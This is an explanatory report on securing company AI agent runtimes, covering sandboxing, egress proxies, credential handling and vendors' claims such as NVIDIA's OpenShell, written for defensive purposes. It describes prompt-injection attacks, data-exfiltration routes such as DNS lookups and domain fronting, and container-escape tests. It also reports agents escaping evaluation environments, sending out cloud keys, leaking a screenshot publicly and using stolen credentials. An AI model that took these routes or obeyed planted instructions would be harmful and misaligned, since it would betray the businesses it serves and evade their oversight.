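# Security of AI agent runtimes in companies: sandboxing, privacy routing and vendors' security claims

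## What an agent runtime is asked to protect

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools to complete a task. The tools might read a mailbox, query a database, run a command or send money. Companies now connect agents to their email, code, payment systems and customer records, and a growing number of vendors sell software and hardware that surrounds the agent and restricts what it can do. These vendors say the restrictions hold even when the model misbehaves. To judge that claim, readers need some idea of how an agent comes to act and what a company could lose when it acts badly.

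### Agents, harnesses and runtimes

A language model only produces text. The harness is the software that turns this text into actions. It connects the model to its tools, files and memory, and runs it in a loop. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop. It starts when an event arrives, such as a message or a scheduled trigger. The harness gathers the relevant context (earlier conversation, stored memory, descriptions of the available tools) into a list of messages and passes the list to the model. If the model's output contains a tool call, the harness executes the call, appends the result to the list and sends the list back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches a fixed limit on steps.

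The agent runtime is the environment where the harness and its code run, together with the controls around them. The most familiar control is a sandbox, which limits the files, processes and network addresses that the code inside it can reach. Usage of the term "runtime" varies, and Pirch and colleagues use it for the harness itself.

Suppose a company runs an accounts-payable agent. Suppliers email invoices to a shared mailbox. The agent reads each email, looks up the purchase order and the supplier's bank details in the company's records and, if the figures match, instructs a payment service to pay. The model belongs to an outside provider, so at every turn of the loop the harness sends that provider the message list, including the invoices and records. The job requires four credentials (keys, tokens or passwords that let their holder use a service), one each for the mailbox, the records,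 the payment service and the model provider.

An ordinary invoice-processing program could hold the same four credentials, but its programmers would have fixed in advance what it does with them, and an auditor could check by reading the code. Nobody can determine an agent's actions in advance by reading its code. NVIDIA (2026), the chip maker whose OpenShell platform is one of the best-known agent runtimes, describes agents as working out their actions while they pursue a goal. Pirch and colleagues make a similar point about skills, the written instructions that users install to prepare an agent for a new job. The same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text, some of which comes from strangers in the case of the accounts-payable agent.

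### Text that outsiders can write

Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads, written to make the agent follow an attacker's instructions. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Willison explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that the operator's instructions and the contents of an email reach the model as one sequence of tokens (the units of text a model processes), and that models cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. He distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to produce something its vendor forbids. An attacker can use prompt injection to steal from the user, while jailbreaking mostly embarrasses the vendor.

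*Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct injection, where the person typing to the agent is the attacker, from indirect injection, where the attacker controls a web page, document or message that the agent later processes. Anyone who knows the address for invoices can attempt an indirect injection against the accounts-payable agent. The survey cites a real flaw from mid-2025, EchoLeak, which let attackers use emails containing crafted prompts to make Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without the user doing anything.

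Willison grants that telling the model to ignore such instructions makes an attack less likely to succeed, but an attacker can rephrase without limit. Pirch and colleagues add that security guidance in an agent's instruction files works only through the model, so later text can bypass it. Products that try to detect injections face the same difficulty. Willison is scornful of those that advertise catching 95% of attacks, which he regards as a failing grade in web security. These weaknesses are the main argument for putting controls in the runtime, which enforces them even if the model has been persuaded.

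The underlying weakness is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story about a compiler on a commercial time-sharing computer. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive their debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had the right to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the company's billing records. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and its own permission to write in the directory, and had no way to keep the two apart.

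A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority for that person's purpose. For example, a fraudster might email the accounts-payable agent to say that a supplier has changed banks and that the balance is due today. The fraudster has no access to the payment service, but the agent does. If the model treats the email as genuine, the agent sends the money through the approved channel with a valid credential. Hardy's remedy was to give the compiler a separate token for each file, which both named the file and authorised writing to it. A harness can similarly attach separate authority to each tool, but the model still decides which tool to use, and any text in the message list can influence that decision.

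Willison pointed out that data theft is easy when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, fetch the data and send it out. His example is a GitHub connector that could read public issues (which anyone can file), read private code repositories, and create pull requests that exposed what it had read. Data can also leave through less obvious channels, such as a request to load an image or a link that the user clicks.

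The accounts-payable agent has all three abilities, and even the reference line on a payment reaches an outsider. Willison advises users to avoid the combination. A finance department can hardly do that, because an agent must read supplier email, consult the records and send information out to pay invoices. The department can only narrow each ability. The fraudulent payment described above requires only untrusted content and the power to pay, so a runtime could prevent Willison's combination and still allow the fraud.

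### Four harms

A control that stops one kind of harm can leave another untouched, which is why it pays to keep four of them apart.

Damage to the host machine is the risk that sandboxes address most directly. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, written by the company's AI Red Team, gives examples from coding agents, which run commands with the same permissions as the person using them. An agent that can write outside its working folder can alter a start-up file that the computer runs automatically, or plant a doctored copy of a common program such as Python. In the finance office, an invoice attachment could similarly lead the agent to run code that puts malware on the server.

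The Red Team lists login keys for other systems and files of access tokens as typical targets of credential theft. A stolen payment key, for example, works from the thief's own computer, where none of the controls around the agent apply, until someone revokes it or it expires.

Data leaks when it reaches someone with no right to it, even if that recipient is not an attacker. The accounts-payable agent sends supplier records to the model provider in normal operation, though the company may have promised its suppliers not to share them. Privacy routing addresses this case by having a component outside the agent decide which model, local or external, may receive a given request and its data.

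The last harm is misuse of authority that the agent legitimately holds. An example is the fraudulent payment, which changes no file on the host, exposes no key and need not leak any records. This harm does not require an attacker. TechTarget's *Nvidia NemoClaw, JFrog shore up OpenClaw security* mentions attempts to delete an entire email inbox among the early blunders of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. Chhabra and colleagues observe that a badly worded request can accidentally override an agent's standing instructions. The guidance from NVIDIA's Red Team does not cover inaccurate or manipulated output from AI tools, and treats such output as the user's responsibility. That is reasonable for advice about sandboxes, but it leaves out what is probably the most expensive failure for a company whose agent pays bills.

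### What the controls have to satisfy

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) stated the principle of least privilege for computers whose users did not all trust one another. Under this principle, every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident and reduces the number of programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. The accounts-payable agent, for example, could read emails but not delete them, read bank details but not edit them, and pay only accounts already on file, up to some limit. However tightly the company restricted the agent, it would still have to let it make payments. The principle is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs because the company must choose the privileges before anyone knows which actions the agent will attempt.

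Something then has to enforce the limits. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, took up this problem for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. His panel assumed a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could write and run arbitrary programs. An agent that has swallowed a prompt injection is in much the same position. The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what it may do. Anderson set three conditions for it:

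- It must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter the checker can grant itself anything.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs bypass the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same conditions.
- It must be small enough that people can analyse and test it completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

Anderson applied the conditions to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, and found that it failed them. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the system suspended that check while its supervisor program worked on a user's behalf. The supervisor could not serve as the checker either, because it and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify.

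The policy engine is an agent runtime's closest equivalent to a reference monitor. It checks each attempted action against written rules and allows or denies it. Vendors often address the first two conditions by placing the engine outside the agent's process and routing all traffic through it. The size condition is harder to meet, because the engine depends on an operating system, the software that creates the sandbox and the underlying hardware. A modern operating-system kernel alone is many times larger than GCOS III. All the components that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold make up the trusted computing base. The definition in ATIS's *trusted computing base (TCB)* covers hardware, firmware and software, and an accompanying note adds that the policy's parameters must be entered correctly. The guarantee therefore also depends on the person who writes the rules. If the rule is "allow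 any request to the payment service", even a flawless engine will allow the fraudster's payment.

### How the market arose

OpenClaw led to products that address these concerns. Peter Steinberger, a programmer working alone, created it in November 2025 as a personal assistant that runs on the user's own machine. Its popularity surged in January 2026. Stars on the code-sharing site GitHub are a rough measure of developers' interest, and TechTarget counted 190,000 for OpenClaw within two weeks and more than 250,000 by mid-March. To be useful, such an agent needs its owner's files, account credentials and access keys.

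Vendors moved quickly. In early March Docker, whose software packages programs into isolated containers, added support to its sandboxes for NanoClaw, a slimmed-down relative of OpenClaw. On 16 March NVIDIA introduced NemoClaw, a set of tools that runs OpenClaw inside the new OpenShell runtime, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia launches NemoClaw, Agent Toolkit to enhance AI agents* (2026). NVIDIA argued at the launch that an agent with built-in guardrails has to police itself, while OpenShell places constraints on the agent's environment, and "the agent cannot override them, even if compromised". This claim is strong but narrow, because an agent can make a fraudulent payment within its permissions without overriding any constraint.

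The Omdia analyst Torsten Volk told TechTarget that week that the idea was not new. OpenShell had 55 stars at the time. Companies took more interest over the following months. In September NVIDIA combined OpenShell with Sentry, a design for monitoring agents from a separate processor. NVIDIA said more than 100 organisations were working with the combined platform, according to Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, which also notes that the launch followed reports of agents crossing security boundaries. Anthropic and Microsoft were among the partners, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* noted that Google, OpenAI and Meta were absent. By October two large banks, BBVA and Santander, were exploring NVIDIA's wider reference architecture, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security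 architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026).

Rival products appeared over the same months. InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) reports that Docker began hosting sandboxes on its own infrastructure, each in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. Microsoft promoted its own cloud service, which Hulme's *Designing agent-first platforms with Azure Container Apps Sandboxes* (2026) presented in September. Akamai sells a sandbox that blocks outbound access by default and confines the agent's code with WebAssembly, a format for running programs in isolation. Other companies build on NVIDIA's design. Spectro Cloud's product gives every run its own microVM and keeps the real credentials outside it, according to Help Net Security's *Spectro Cloud previews PaletteAI Agent Launchpad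 for air-gapped AI deployments* (2026).

### What would count as a security case

A security case is a structured argument that a system is secure enough for a stated use, made of claims, assumptions and evidence. A list of features alone does not make that argument. For the accounts-payable agent, one claim might be that no text in a supplier's email can cause a payment to a bank account that staff have not approved. This claim depends on the assumptions that the payment service rejects unapproved accounts, that the agent cannot edit the list of approved accounts, and that every payment request passes through the check. Each assumption needs its own evidence, which a buyer can ask for.

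Evidence that a system is secure tends to fall short because, as Saltzer and Schroeder explain, security is a negative requirement. The aim is to prevent all unauthorised use, and proving this would require showing that the designers anticipated every possible threat.

An argument from design can show which attacks a mechanism would block if its makers built it and its owners configured it as described. A formal proof can show that a stated property holds in every case the mathematical model covers, but Anderson also required a demonstration that the real system corresponds to the model. A controlled test can show whether particular attacks succeeded under known conditions. Anderson warned that if all the attacks fail, one may conclude only that the system's security is unknown. Recorded flaws and incidents can show how systems have broken, though a short record may only mean that few people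 have looked.

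## What isolation guarantees by design

A sandbox's guarantees can be argued from its design because nearly everything a program does to the outside world goes through one piece of software, the operating-system kernel. A program has to make a system call to the kernel to open a file, start another program or contact a network address. A sandbox can restrict what the kernel allows the program to do, or it can put a different kernel between the program and the machine. That choice explains much of the difference in strength between products.

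### Sandboxes that share the host's kernel

An ordinary container, such as a Docker container, combines two Linux features. Namespaces limit what a process can see by giving it its own process list, file system view and network interfaces, so an accounts-payable agent in a container cannot see the payroll program on the same server. Control groups limit how much memory and processor time a set of processes can use, which stops a runaway loop from using up what other programs need. Containers run at close to full speed because their processes call the host's kernel directly, and most Linux programs work in them unchanged.

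These guarantees hold only if the host's kernel has no exploitable bug. Superuser, an online magazine about open-source infrastructure, reported in April 2026 on a panel where engineers from Google, Ant Group and NVIDIA discussed this problem. An attacker whose code escapes from a container reaches the host's kernel and can move from there to other workloads. User namespaces partly address this by mapping the administrator account inside the container to an unprivileged account on the host, so escaped code has few rights there. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* recommends them on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, but only for clusters without GPUs. OpenShell leaves them off by default, and NVIDIA has not verified that its own GPU plugin works with them.

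Two further Linux features, seccomp and Landlock, limit what an attacker can do. Seccomp lets a process install a filter on system calls, after which the kernel refuses the forbidden calls from that process and all its child processes. OpenShell's filters block calls that mount file systems, load code into the kernel or read another process's memory, among others. Landlock lets a process restrict its own file access, and the process cannot lift those restrictions afterwards. By default, OpenShell lets the agent read system folders such as /usr and /etc but write only to its working folder and /tmp. A malicious invoice attachment could still damage files in the working folder, but it could not install an altered copy of Python among the system's programs.

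Both features run inside the kernel they help to protect, so they reduce the number of bugs an attacker can reach but still depend on the rest of the kernel being secure. Alex Zenla, the founder of the security company Edera, argues in LinuxInsider's *Edera Is Closing the GPU Security Gap for Autonomous AI* that one critical kernel bug can undermine namespaces, seccomp and the other container defences together. Edera has an interest in this argument because it sells a stronger alternative, but the point follows from the design. Zenla also cites SandboxEscapeBench, a test of nine models against 18 container-escape scenarios, in which Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 each escaped about half the time. Part of that result reflects careless set-up. The models escaped every time the container had a common configuration mistake, such as access to Docker's control socket, which they could exploit without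 a kernel bug. However, both models are now more than a year old.

These filters mainly reduce compatibility. Debuggers, for example, need some of the calls that OpenShell blocks. OpenShell also requires Linux 6.2 or an equivalent for its basic Landlock rules and will not start without them. By default, it may skip some of the operator's additional file rules if it cannot apply them, in which case it raises a high-severity alert and continues running. Operators can set it to stop at startup instead.

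File rules also get in the way of useful work, as OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* shows. Codex, the harness for OpenAI's coding agent, runs commands in the user's existing environment and restricts them with features built into macOS, Linux and Windows. Its default profile lets commands read most of the disk, because compilers and build tools need files from outside the project. Configuration files that contain access keys may therefore stay readable, so the profile blocks network access. OpenAI concedes that harm remains possible within these limits. For example, the agent could alter a locally installed code formatter, which the user's editor might then run outside the sandbox the next time the user saves a file.

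On Windows, OpenShell is built on Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), according to IT-Online's *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents* (2026). Seccomp and Landlock exist only on Linux, so NVIDIA's account of them does not apply there. A company that runs its agents on Windows needs separate evidence about Microsoft's containers.

### Sandboxes with a kernel of their own

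gVisor is an open-source sandbox that places a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. It answers the container's system calls itself and makes a narrower set of calls to the host. An exploit for a bug in some rarely used Linux call would normally run into gVisor's code instead. Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, recommends this or a virtual machine for any agent that executes code it has generated. With gVisor, the attacker has to find a flaw in gVisor and, in most cases, another in the part of the host's kernel that gVisor still uses.

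The extra step slows down programs that make many system calls. Compatibility has become less of a worry. Perot and Chen (2026) ran three agent harnesses in gVisor, including OpenClaw, as well as the Chrome browser, AI models on GPUs and Docker itself. They described the results in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, an April post on the project's own blog. Containers could not find each other by name as they usually do in Docker, so they assigned fixed addresses. The OpenClaw container ran as administrator, which they considered harmless because that status does not give it administrator rights on the host. A demonstration by a project's own people can be expected to focus on what works, but this one does show that a typical agent can run in gVisor.

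A microVM boots a complete Linux kernel for each sandbox, and the processor's virtualisation hardware keeps the sandbox's memory separate from the host's. Kata Containers packages microVMs so that Kubernetes can manage them like containers. An attacker who takes over the guest's kernel controls a virtual machine that contains only one agent. To break out of it, the attacker needs a flaw in the hypervisor (the software that creates and runs virtual machines), in the host software that supports it or in the processor. The panellists in Superuser also liked that the operator can easily delete the machine after each task, which leaves nothing in memory for the next agent. Janet Kuo of Google thought that ordinary containers may be fine for agents that only summarise text, but that agents that run generated code or shell commands need stronger isolation.

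Zvonko Kaiser of NVIDIA pointed out on the same panel that whoever owns the infrastructure can still read a Kata sandbox's memory. When a company runs its agent in microVMs rented from a cloud provider, the isolation protects the provider from the agent, but the provider can read the company's supplier records. Confidential computing addresses this problem by keeping memory encrypted while programs use it.

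The slowdown from isolation is hard to quantify. A microVM takes time to start and needs memory for its own kernel. Narasimha notes that a Kubernetes project for agent sandboxes keeps a pool of them already running to shorten the wait, but he leaves measuring the overhead to future work. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* reports that NVIDIA promises "minimal overhead" for OpenShell on its own Vera processors, but that phrase is too vague for a buyer to plan with. The accounts-payable agent probably spends most of its time waiting for a model to answer, so a slower sandbox would hardly matter. It could matter more for an agent that compiles software all day, and its owner would benefit from timing real builds under each option.

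WebAssembly is hard to place in this order of strength because it usually isolates a single tool rather than the whole agent. A developer compiles the tool into WebAssembly's instruction format, and the program that runs it confines it to its own block of memory. The tool cannot make system calls, and the only outside functions it can call are those the surrounding program gives it. A PDF reader built this way could receive the bytes of an invoice and return the text, with no means of opening a file or a network connection. The guarantee depends on the WebAssembly runtime having no exploitable bugs and on which functions the tool is given, since a function that fetches any web address would undo much of the benefit. The main drawback is compatibility, because someone has to compile each tool for the format and large existing programs may need substantial changes.

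### OpenShell from start-up to request

OpenShell adds its own controls on top of whichever of these technologies the operator chooses. NVIDIA's *Sandbox Compute Drivers* lists Docker, Podman (a similar container tool), microVMs and Kubernetes. A buyer who knows that an agent "runs in OpenShell" but not which of these it runs on therefore knows little about how strong its isolation is.

NVIDIA's *OpenShell* describes four components. The sandbox holds the agent. Each sandbox has a supervisor, which checks outbound requests against the policy. A gateway creates and manages many sandboxes and their policies, and a policy prover analyses the permissions that a policy grants. The current documentation sets out the start-up in detail, and in outline it goes like this:

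1. The gateway has the compute driver (the connection to Docker, Kubernetes or a virtual machine) create the sandbox. The driver blocks direct network access. A Docker container gets no networking, and a virtual machine gets no network device.
2. A small program inside the sandbox, called the sandbox runtime, confirms that it has no administrator rights and that the kernel supports the necessary restrictions. If either check fails, it refuses to go on.
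3. The runtime installs a first system-call filter. The supervisor then verifies the boundary and allows the launch.
4. A new process applies the file rules and further system-call filters to itself, and only then starts the agent.

The restrictions are in place before any of the agent's code runs. If the agent then tries to contact the payment service, the sandbox runtime passes the request over a private channel to the supervisor. The supervisor checks the address, the port and the program making the connection against the policy, and refuses the request if no rule matches. The operator can also write rules about individual requests, for instance to allow reading from a service but not writing to it. By default, the supervisor logs requests that break these rules but still forwards them until the operator switches to enforcement. The supervisor also keeps the real credentials outside the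 sandbox and adds them to approved requests.

NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*, as documented in May 2026, described a supervisor that ran inside the sandbox workload and launched the agent as a restricted child process. NVIDIA's March claim of "out-of-process" enforcement was accurate, but the supervisor and the agent shared a workload. NVIDIA has since moved the supervisor outside it. If the supervisor runs on the same server as a Docker sandbox, however, both still depend on the same kernel, and one kernel exploit could reach both. With a microVM, the attacker would first have to break out of the virtual machine.

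The gateway makes a large fleet manageable but concentrates risk, because anyone who controls it can loosen the rules for many sandboxes at once. NVIDIA warns operators not to place a user's login certificate inside a sandbox, which would make the agent's identity indistinguishable from the user's. On Kubernetes, the block on direct connections works only if the operator's network plugin enforces it, so the plugin is also part of the trusted computing base.

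Outsiders can examine all of this because the code is open source. In November 2026 NVIDIA gave OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a nonprofit within the Linux Foundation. The organisations building OpenShell into their products will govern it, according to *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure* (Barkley, 2026).

### Rules that change while the agent runs

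OpenShell locks the file and process rules when it creates a sandbox. To change them, the operator has to destroy the sandbox and create another. Network rules and credentials can change while the agent is working.

The difference exists because an agent that works for days will eventually need an address that nobody foresaw. OpenShell blocks the connection and shows the request to an operator. If the operator approves, OpenShell adds the address to that sandbox's policy, where it survives restarts and normally stays until somebody destroys the sandbox. Salesforce has connected OpenShell to Slack, a chat service, so that staff can approve or reject requests there, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*.

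A long-lived sandbox will tend to collect permissions this way, and human review may not slow it much. *Anthropic Just Made the Case for MCP Gateways* (nate, 2026), written for Zuplo, a company that sells gateways for agents' tools, quotes Anthropic's finding that users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and gave each one less attention as the prompts multiplied. Anthropic was describing its own products, but a finance clerk facing the twentieth OpenShell request of the week is in a similar position. The file rules will be the same after three months as on the first day, but there is no such guarantee for the network rules, which determine where money and data can go.

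### Monitoring from separate hardware

An attacker who controls the kernel can switch off the restrictions that depend on it and falsify the logs. Kaiser told the panel in Superuser that even without a kernel exploit, anyone who relies on logs from inside a sandbox is trusting the agent to report its own conduct accurately. NVIDIA's answer is Sentry, monitoring software that runs on a BlueField-4 data processing unit, a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic.

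NVIDIA (2026) says this unit sits on the server's only path to the AI model in its Vera Rubin POD systems. The harness must use that path at every turn of its loop. Sentry can therefore inspect the agent's requests and the model's responses, verify identities and enforce rules on access to data and tools, according to The Indian Express' *Amid calls for ‘pacing,’ a new Nvidia safety tool* (2026). In principle, it could continue to do this after an attacker took over the server's kernel. A planted script that no longer needed the model would not appear in those exchanges, though it might show up in other traffic the unit handles.

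NVIDIA says Sentry quarantines an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its software boundary, but that figure is untested. The condition matters more than the speed, because a payment to a fraudster through the approved service does not leave the boundary, so Sentry would need another rule to catch it. HotHardware reported in September that Sentry ran only on NVIDIA's own servers and that the company had given few details of how the containment works. NVIDIA also claims that a system can support up to 20% more agents with Sentry, presumably because the separate unit takes work off the main processor.

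### Emergency stops

Companies also want a switch that lets a person cut off an agent. ServiceNow's AI Passport, which connects to NVIDIA's architecture, lets a business revoke an agent's access across software and hardware within seconds, according to NVIDIA's statement in Help Net Security. CrowdStrike has an AI Kill Switch, and OpenAI's Control Room reportedly takes 35 seconds.

A complete stop must halt the agent's process and cancel its credentials. Otherwise, a stolen payment key still works after the process halts, or the agent keeps running with everything it has already read after its credentials are cancelled. Even a complete stop cannot recall money that has reached another bank, retrieve copied records or restore a deleted inbox without a backup. It also leaves in place whatever the agent set up elsewhere, such as the altered code formatter in OpenAI's example or a payment already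 scheduled with the payment service for Friday.

A stopping time means little unless it is clear when the clock starts. If the 35 seconds run from an operator's order, they leave out the time it takes to notice that something is wrong, work out which agent is responsible and decide to act. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that rapid autonomous activity can make unexpected behaviour harder to detect. If the accounts-payable agent pays an invoice every ten seconds, a 35-second stop lets three or four more payments through, which a company could tolerate. But the company may not learn that it has paid a fraudster until the real supplier asks for its money, perhaps a month later, and by then the speed of the stop makes no difference.

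### The case for enforcement outside the agent

All these products place enforcement outside the agent's process. The best argument for this starts from Narasimha's assumption that after a successful injection, the attacker controls every later choice of tool and every value the agent passes to it. The model's training and instructions then offer no protection, and only the environment limits what the attacker can do. If the environment does block an action, the buyer doesn't need to estimate how easily an injection can manipulate the model, and the protection remains when the model is replaced.

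Anthropic's figures, as nate relays them, show why a buyer might want that. Prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but the rate rose to 5 or 6% after a hundred attempts by an attacker who adapted to failure. An attacker can make a hundred attempts through a mailbox that accepts invoices from anyone. In a separate exercise, Anthropic's testers tricked an employee into starting the company's coding agent with a prompt to read cloud access keys and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from a legitimate user, so there was no outside text for the model to identify as suspicious. A network rule that blocked the outside address would have stopped the transfer every time.

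It follows from this argument that limits outside the agent are necessary, but not that they are sufficient, and NVIDIA's promotional material blurs the distinction. NVIDIA says on one page that a compromised agent cannot leak credentials or private data, and further down that it cannot move data out of its sandbox "unless the policy explicitly allows it". The second statement is the accurate one. NVIDIA's security guide for operators treats every allowed address as a possible route for stolen data, and the accounts-payable agent needs several such addresses to do its job. OpenAI accepts this limitation for Codex and relies on training to make the model use its permitted access as the user intended.

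Controls outside the model can also fail. NVIDIA cites reports from several AI labs of agents that broke out of the evaluation environments meant to contain them. It reasonably argues that these escapes call for better independent controls, but the evaluation environments were themselves controls outside the model.

### The browser comparison

NVIDIA often compares its runtime to a browser tab. The comparison is a good description of how to protect the host, since a browser runs code from strangers all day and that code seldom damages the computer. NVIDIA's history is slightly off, though. It says the web became safe when browsers stopped trusting the code in web pages and isolated each page in its own tab, and that companies such as Amazon were built on the resulting trust. Chrome brought sandboxed tabs to a wide public only in 2008, when Amazon had been selling books for over a decade.

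The browser comparison fails for data. Browsers can keep websites apart because websites rarely need each other's data. A news site, for example, has no use for a reader's bank balance. Companies, however, deploy agents to combine data from many systems. The accounts-payable agent has to read a stranger's email alongside the supplier's bank details and then instruct the payment service. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents, including NVIDIA's NemoClaw, and found that all four put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context. The browser equivalent would be a single tab where every website could read every other site's data and use all the owner's logins. A sandbox around that tab would protect the computer but not the owner's bank account.

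Browsers ran into a version of this problem. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page causes the visitor's browser to send a request to another site, such as a bank, and the browser attaches the visitor's login. The browser acts as a confused deputy, and putting each page in its own sandbox does not prevent the attack. Websites had to add their own checks to confirm that a request came from their pages.

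A company could get closer to the isolation of real browser tabs by dividing the work between two agents. One would read supplier email and pass on only an invoice number and an amount. The other would make the payment using bank details from the company's records, without ever seeing the email. This follows Narasimha's advice not to combine the three abilities in Willison's warning in one session without human approval. New bank details sent by email would then never reach the agent that pays. This would block false claims that a supplier has changed banks, but a person would have to handle real changes, so the company would lose some of the convenience it bought the agent for.

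### The accounts-payable agent in a perfect microVM

If the company keeps its single agent and runs it in a flawless microVM, on a flawless hypervisor and processor, the risk of damage to the host almost disappears. Malware in an invoice attachment can damage only a virtual machine that the company already planned to delete, unless the agent exports an infected file and an employee opens it elsewhere.

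A microVM protects the host from the guest, so it does not protect a payment key that the harness keeps inside the guest. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions can read the key and send it out through any channel the company left open.

Data can also leak despite isolation. The model provider still receives the supplier records, and the agent may send data elsewhere even without an attacker. When Perot and Chen asked OpenClaw for a screenshot, it had no way to display the image in its web interface, so it uploaded the image to a public hosting service and replied with a link. The screenshot showed only the gVisor website, so nobody was harmed, but an agent that did the same with a supplier's bank statement would have leaked it even with the sandbox working correctly.

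Isolation does not prevent an agent from misusing the authority it has been given. A microVM would not block a payment to a fraudster's account by an agent whose job is to pay suppliers. The Indian Express describes an agent that is allowed to fetch an invoice from one folder while OpenShell keeps it away from unrelated systems, and adds that the platform does not by itself stop a model from making mistakes.

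## Network limits and credentials kept outside the agent

The accounts-payable agent needs a network connection to pay invoices. Agent runtimes therefore send outbound traffic through an egress proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards or blocks each request. The proxy can also add keys to the agent's requests, so the agent doesn't need to hold them.

### One request through the proxy

Suppose the agent needs a supplier's bank details. A program in the sandbox sends a request to the records service, with a host name (records.example.com), a method (GET, which by convention reads data) and a path (/suppliers/4471). OpenShell's proxy blocks the request unless the operator has listed the host, which is called default denial. In a demonstration from NVIDIA's early instructions, a request from a new sandbox for a line of text from GitHub fails with a proxy error until the operator loads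 a policy that lists GitHub's host.

NVIDIA has operators tie each allowed host to named programs, so the finance department could let the records tool contact the records service but block the same connection from a script that arrived in an invoice attachment. This does little to restrain the agent itself, because an agent that can run the records tool can also run it for an attacker.

At this stage the proxy can read the host but not the method or path, because TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, encrypts them. To read them, the proxy has to act as the other end of the encrypted connection. It decrypts the request, checks it, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real service. The proxy then handles the supplier's bank details in plain text, so it is part of the trusted computing base for confidentiality as well as for access.

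Once the proxy can read a request, it can allow or refuse it based on its method and path. In NVIDIA's GitHub demonstration, the new policy allowed a GET request and refused a POST request to file an issue. The more detailed sample rules in NVIDIA's *Providers v2* allow GET requests for certain projects, but only with tags that start with "prod-" or "staging-", and refuse any attempt to delete a project. The finance department could allow GET requests under /suppliers/ and refuse everything else on that host. The agent could then read bank details but not change them, provided the operator has switched these rules from logging to enforcement.

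The HTTP method is only a rough guide to what a request does. Some services use POST for searches, and GraphQL, a query language for web services, usually sends reads and writes to the same path. OpenShell can inspect GraphQL requests to distinguish reads from writes. A read can also leak data, since an agent could put a supplier's account number in the path of a GET request to a site whose logs the attacker can see.

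The proxy must also interpret each request exactly as the receiving service does. OpenShell version 0.0.18 fixed a flaw of this kind, according to a change log in a copy of the code kept by the GitHub account ellamind. The proxy had accepted requests that stated their length twice with different values. If the proxy used one value and the service used the other, the service could treat the end of an approved request as the start of a new one that the proxy had not checked.

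A sandboxed program can leak data through host name lookups. If it looks up a made-up name that contains a secret and ends in the attacker's domain, the attacker's name server receives the query, including the secret. NVIDIA's Red Team recommends limiting lookups to designated, trusted servers, but this helps only if those servers refuse to forward queries for unknown domains. A simpler option is to give the sandbox no lookup service and have the proxy look up the hosts on its list.

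### What a list of host names cannot check

Many egress controls check only the host name. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* is unusually open about the gaps this leaves in the sandbox for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, the sandbox's proxy allows or refuses a connection based on the host name the program supplies, and does not decrypt the traffic.

A program can exploit this through domain fronting. Many websites share the servers of a large content delivery network. The program names an allowed site when it opens the connection, then requests a different site on the same network inside the encrypted part. The proxy can read only the allowed name, so the program may reach a host that the operator never approved.

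The proxy also can't distinguish downloads from uploads, and Anthropic warns that the agent can send data to any domain on the list. If an attacker has an account on an allowed service, such as a file-storage site, the planted email could include the attacker's key and instructions to upload the supplier records with it. A proxy that decrypts traffic can prevent this by removing any key the agent supplies, as OpenShell does on its separate route for model calls.

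For stricter requirements, Anthropic suggests a proxy that decrypts traffic. The operator has to install the proxy's certificate in the sandbox so that programs there will accept the proxy in place of the real service. Some programs ignore the usual proxy settings, including the standard fetch function in Node.js, a common environment for running JavaScript. If the sandbox has no other route to the network, these programs can't connect. Anthropic considers the simpler design adequate for many individual developers. For an agent with access to bank details, the extra work of managing certificates and dealing with broken tools seems worth it.

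### Placeholders instead of keys

OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials, among other means, to reach Hugging Face's production systems earlier in 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Nvidia has a fix for rogue AI agents*. Credential injection aims to keep usable credentials out of the sandbox. The agent holds a placeholder, and a component outside the sandbox replaces it with the real secret as the request goes to the service.

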